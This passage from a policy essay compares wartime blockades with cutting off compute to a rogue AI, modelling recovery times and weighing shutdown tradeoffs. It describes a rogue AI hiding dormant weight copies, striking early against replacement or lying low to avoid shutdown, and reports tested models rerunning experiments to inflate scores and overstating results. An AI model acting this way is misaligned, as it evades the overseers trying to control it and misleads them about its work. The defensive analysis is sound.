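| Japan, 1941–45: oil, then shipping | About 14 months of oil | Industrial imports, to make room for food | Scrap metal, hastily built ships | None; it seized oilfields | Attacked in December 1941 |
| Iran, 2026: oil sales and sea trade | Stored crude | Cheap imports | Road and rail | Iraq, Turkey, the Emirates | Debated running the blockade |
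| China, since 2022: AI chips | Chipmaking machines and processors | Less important computing | Home-made chips, efficient models | Smugglers, foreign data centres | Restricted rare earths |
| A rogue AI: compute | Money and copies of its weights, but no stored compute | Work that matters least to its goals | More efficient methods, smaller models | Cloud companies, people it pays or persuades | Hide, or act early |

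**Stocks and essential uses.** Nobody can store computing time for later. Germany's fuel reserves kept its tanks moving after bombers hit the refineries, but a program stops as soon as its chips lose power. The stock $S$ in the formula from the ball-bearing case is therefore zero, and essential uses run short immediately when the remaining supply falls below what they need.

An AI system that resists may need very little compute to cause harm. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimated the compute required for harmful campaigns such as voice-clone scams and networks of fake social media accounts. If small models turn out to be good enough, which is not yet certain, any campaign it considered would need at most ten ageing data-centre chips. A system with 10,000 such chips could then lose 99.9% of them and still run one campaign.

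*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that more dangerous plans need more compute. If so, denying compute would do more to prevent a catastrophe than to stop fraud. A patient system could partly get around the shortage by running slowly, because a plan that needs a lot of compute does not always need it quickly.

Cloud companies could weaken a compute blockade by selling to the AI, as Danish merchants weakened the blockade of Germany in 1914 by trading with it. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional scenario, cloud companies oppose strict identity checks because rogue AIs are good customers. One provider notices that an AI is probably renting its machines and sells copies of the model instead of telling the authorities, who would have confiscated it without compensation. The incentive is plausible, and a government could change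 it cheaply by paying providers for the business they lose when they report a suspicious customer.

Copying a model's weights takes only storage space and a connection, whereas dispersing German factories used up scarce building materials. Gruetzemacher warns that a system might leave dormant copies on ordinary devices and restart one when the restrictions ended. If the defenders relaxed the restrictions before finding those copies, they would lose the progress they had made, much as the pause in the blockade of Iran let it refill its treasury. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would be safer, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do it without a near-extinction disaster.

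Japan attacked in 1941 because it expected to be weaker later. An AI that expects its developer to replace it could strike for the same reason, and Gruetzemacher thinks such a system might take large risks. It might also be reluctant to build a more capable successor. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* argues that the AI would first have to make sure the successor shared its goals, a problem human researchers have not solved, so it might flee instead.

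Other writers expect the AI to keep quiet. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, which compares several fictional scenarios, has its AI lie low to avoid provoking a worldwide shutdown of AI chips. The system's choice depends partly on how ready the defenders are. A government that announces a shutdown and then spends weeks arranging it gives the AI a deadline and time to act before it. The government would do better to have the legal powers, contacts and switches in place before the announcement. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends working out emergency procedures in advance.

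**Measuring success.** The campaign would succeed if the system could no longer do harm, but this would be hard to confirm because a hidden AI looks the same as a deleted one. The number of copies deleted would be as poor a guide as the tonnage that German submarines sank in 1917. Even identifying the opponent may be hard. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. The defenders could track unexplained use of electricity and rented computers, and plant tempting targets to see whether anything attacks them. Finding no activity for a long time would be encouraging but not conclusive.

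### How quickly better methods could replace lost compute

An AI that loses chips can try to find methods that need fewer of them. If a fraction $r$ of its compute remains, and its methods become $g$ times as efficient each year, it can do as much as before after

$$t=\frac{\ln(1/r)}{\ln g}\text{ years.}$$

Suppose an AI system loses 90% of its compute, so it needs a tenfold gain in efficiency to recover. If we assume its methods become three times as efficient each year, the recovery time $t$ is ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1 years (25 months). If it makes progress ten times as fast, it recovers in 2.5 months. Losing 99% of its compute instead of 90% only doubles these times, to 50 months and 5 months.

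Progress at ten times the usual pace is a strong assumption. If it lasted a full year, it would fit ten years of progress into one and make the methods 59,000 times as efficient. A burst of 2.5 months is easier to believe.

The calculation also leaves out the compute an AI needs to do research, both to run itself and to run its experiments. OpenRSI, a project that tests AI research agents, lists sample training projects that need between about 5,800 and 20,900 H100-hours per run. The longest would take about 21 hours on 1,000 H100s but nearly nine days on 100, and the AI might have to try dozens of ideas before one worked.

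To include this, let $E$ be effective compute, meaning the remaining chips multiplied by the gain in efficiency, with the level before the cut equal to 1. If the pace of research is proportional to $E^\beta$, recovery takes

$$t=\frac{r^{-\beta}-1}{\beta\ln g}\text{ years.}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how much research depends on compute. As it approaches zero, the formula turns into the simpler one above.

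| How the pace of research depends on effective compute | Recovery from a 90% loss, threefold progress a year | At ten times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all ($\beta=0$) | 25 months | 2.5 months |
| With its square root ($\beta=0.5$) | 47 months | 4.7 months |
| In proportion ($\beta=1$) | 98 months | 9.8 months |

In the last two rows, research speeds up again as the AI improves, because better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If they reduced only the compute needed to run the AI, research in the proportional case would stay at a tenth of its old pace, and recovery would take 21 years, or 25 months for the fast system. Nobody knows the right value of $\beta$, and it probably differs between kinds of research. For example, a researcher can speed up a program using small tests, but may need large training runs to show that a new training method works.

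Even if the AI recovered its old abilities, it would not regain its old position. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, the stock would grow tenfold during the 25 months, and most of the new chips would belong to the defenders.

### What the evidence shows about the pace

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could do this kind of research alone. They gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

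Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. A fugitive AI that mistook luck for improvement in this way would waste scarce compute. But the transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. They may therefore have been gaming the test, which a system working for its own survival would have no reason to do.

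The small budget makes the test more relevant to a rogue AI than to a large company. A single run of any of OpenRSI's sample projects uses more than the 3,000 GPU-hours allowed, so the models worked under the kind of shortage that denying compute would create. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method in their training data, still failed to match it. This suggests that they had trouble carrying out an idea, not only coming up with one.

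Other evidence points to faster progress on narrower work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a training program. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold gain. People were still involved, however, and the result could be checked by timing the program. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also distinguishes between easily checked tasks, on which agents now make progress, and open-ended research.

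So an AI working alone in late 2026 would be unlikely to recover within 2.5 months from losing 90% of its compute. But Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and a test of models from the summer of 2026 is weak evidence about those of 2028. A rogue AI could also recover by adopting methods that human researchers publish. Recovering in 25 months requires only that outside progress continues at threefold a year and that the AI can apply it with the chips it has left.

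### The case for cutting off compute

Advanced chips come from a few factories, need constant power and eventually fail. Even a very intelligent system cannot run on hardware it doesn't have, and building its own chip industry would take mines, machines and many workers or robots. Gruetzemacher concludes that defenders don't need to outwit the system if they can rely on physical limits it cannot overcome. Unlike a blockaded state, which starts with farms and factories on its own territory, an AI starts with machines that belong to other people.

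Partial denial can also be useful. A 90% cut might leave enough compute for fraud but not for designing a successor, and it would slow the AI's planning while the defenders searched. Defenders with most of the world's compute could run their own AI systems to help. That advantage would matter less if those systems shared the rogue AI's goals, which is one reason to be cautious about relying on copies of the same model.

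### The case against

Hospitals, banks and power companies use the same data centres as the AI. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, governments could eliminate the rogue AIs by closing most data centres, but decide that the economy could not withstand it. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* describes a scenario in which an internet lockdown stops the companies that obey it and causes a worldwide recession, while unauthorised networks keep running. Sanctions have a similar weakness, because they can hurt companies that comply while others evade them.

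How much compute defenders must shut down depends mostly on how well they know where the AI is running. Suppose it uses 1% of the world's compute, spread evenly among ordinary customers. If nobody can tell which chips it is using, cutting off 90% of it means shutting down 90% of the world's compute. If monitoring can identify 5% of chips that run 90% of the AI, the shutdown is one eighteenth the size. Better monitoring beforehand could therefore help more than a more powerful off switch.

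The other objection is that an AI may move faster than officials can cut it off. German repair crews and the owners of shadow tankers needed weeks to recover from a setback, but software can move to another computer in minutes or hours. If officials need two days to approve each shutdown, they may keep cutting off machines the AI has already left. Automatic shutdowns would be faster, but a false alarm could then shut down hospital computers without anyone approving it.

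### Where the comparison fails

In some ways, denial should work better against an AI system than the historical cases suggest. Blockaded governments survived by making other people go hungry and by using armies to seize what they lacked. An AI system has no population to ration, no army for now, and no reserve of computing to run on while it builds substitutes.

In other ways, the comparison makes denial look easier than it would be against an AI. Germany and Japan lost to armies and fleets as well as to shortages, and their governments could order everyone to stop fighting. One copy of an AI might have no power to surrender for the rest. A country short of food also weakens over time, but an AI stored on a disk does not, so defenders cannot count on waiting it out.

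An AI's substitutes also differ from Germany's. Each substitute Germany adopted left it with less in reserve. An AI needs compute to discover a more efficient method, but every copy can then use that method without losing anything. If an AI made its methods ten times as efficient to survive a 90% cut in compute and later got the chips back, it would have ten times its original effective compute, a crude measure of capability. Germany's synthetic petrol plants would not have given it a similar advantage after the war.
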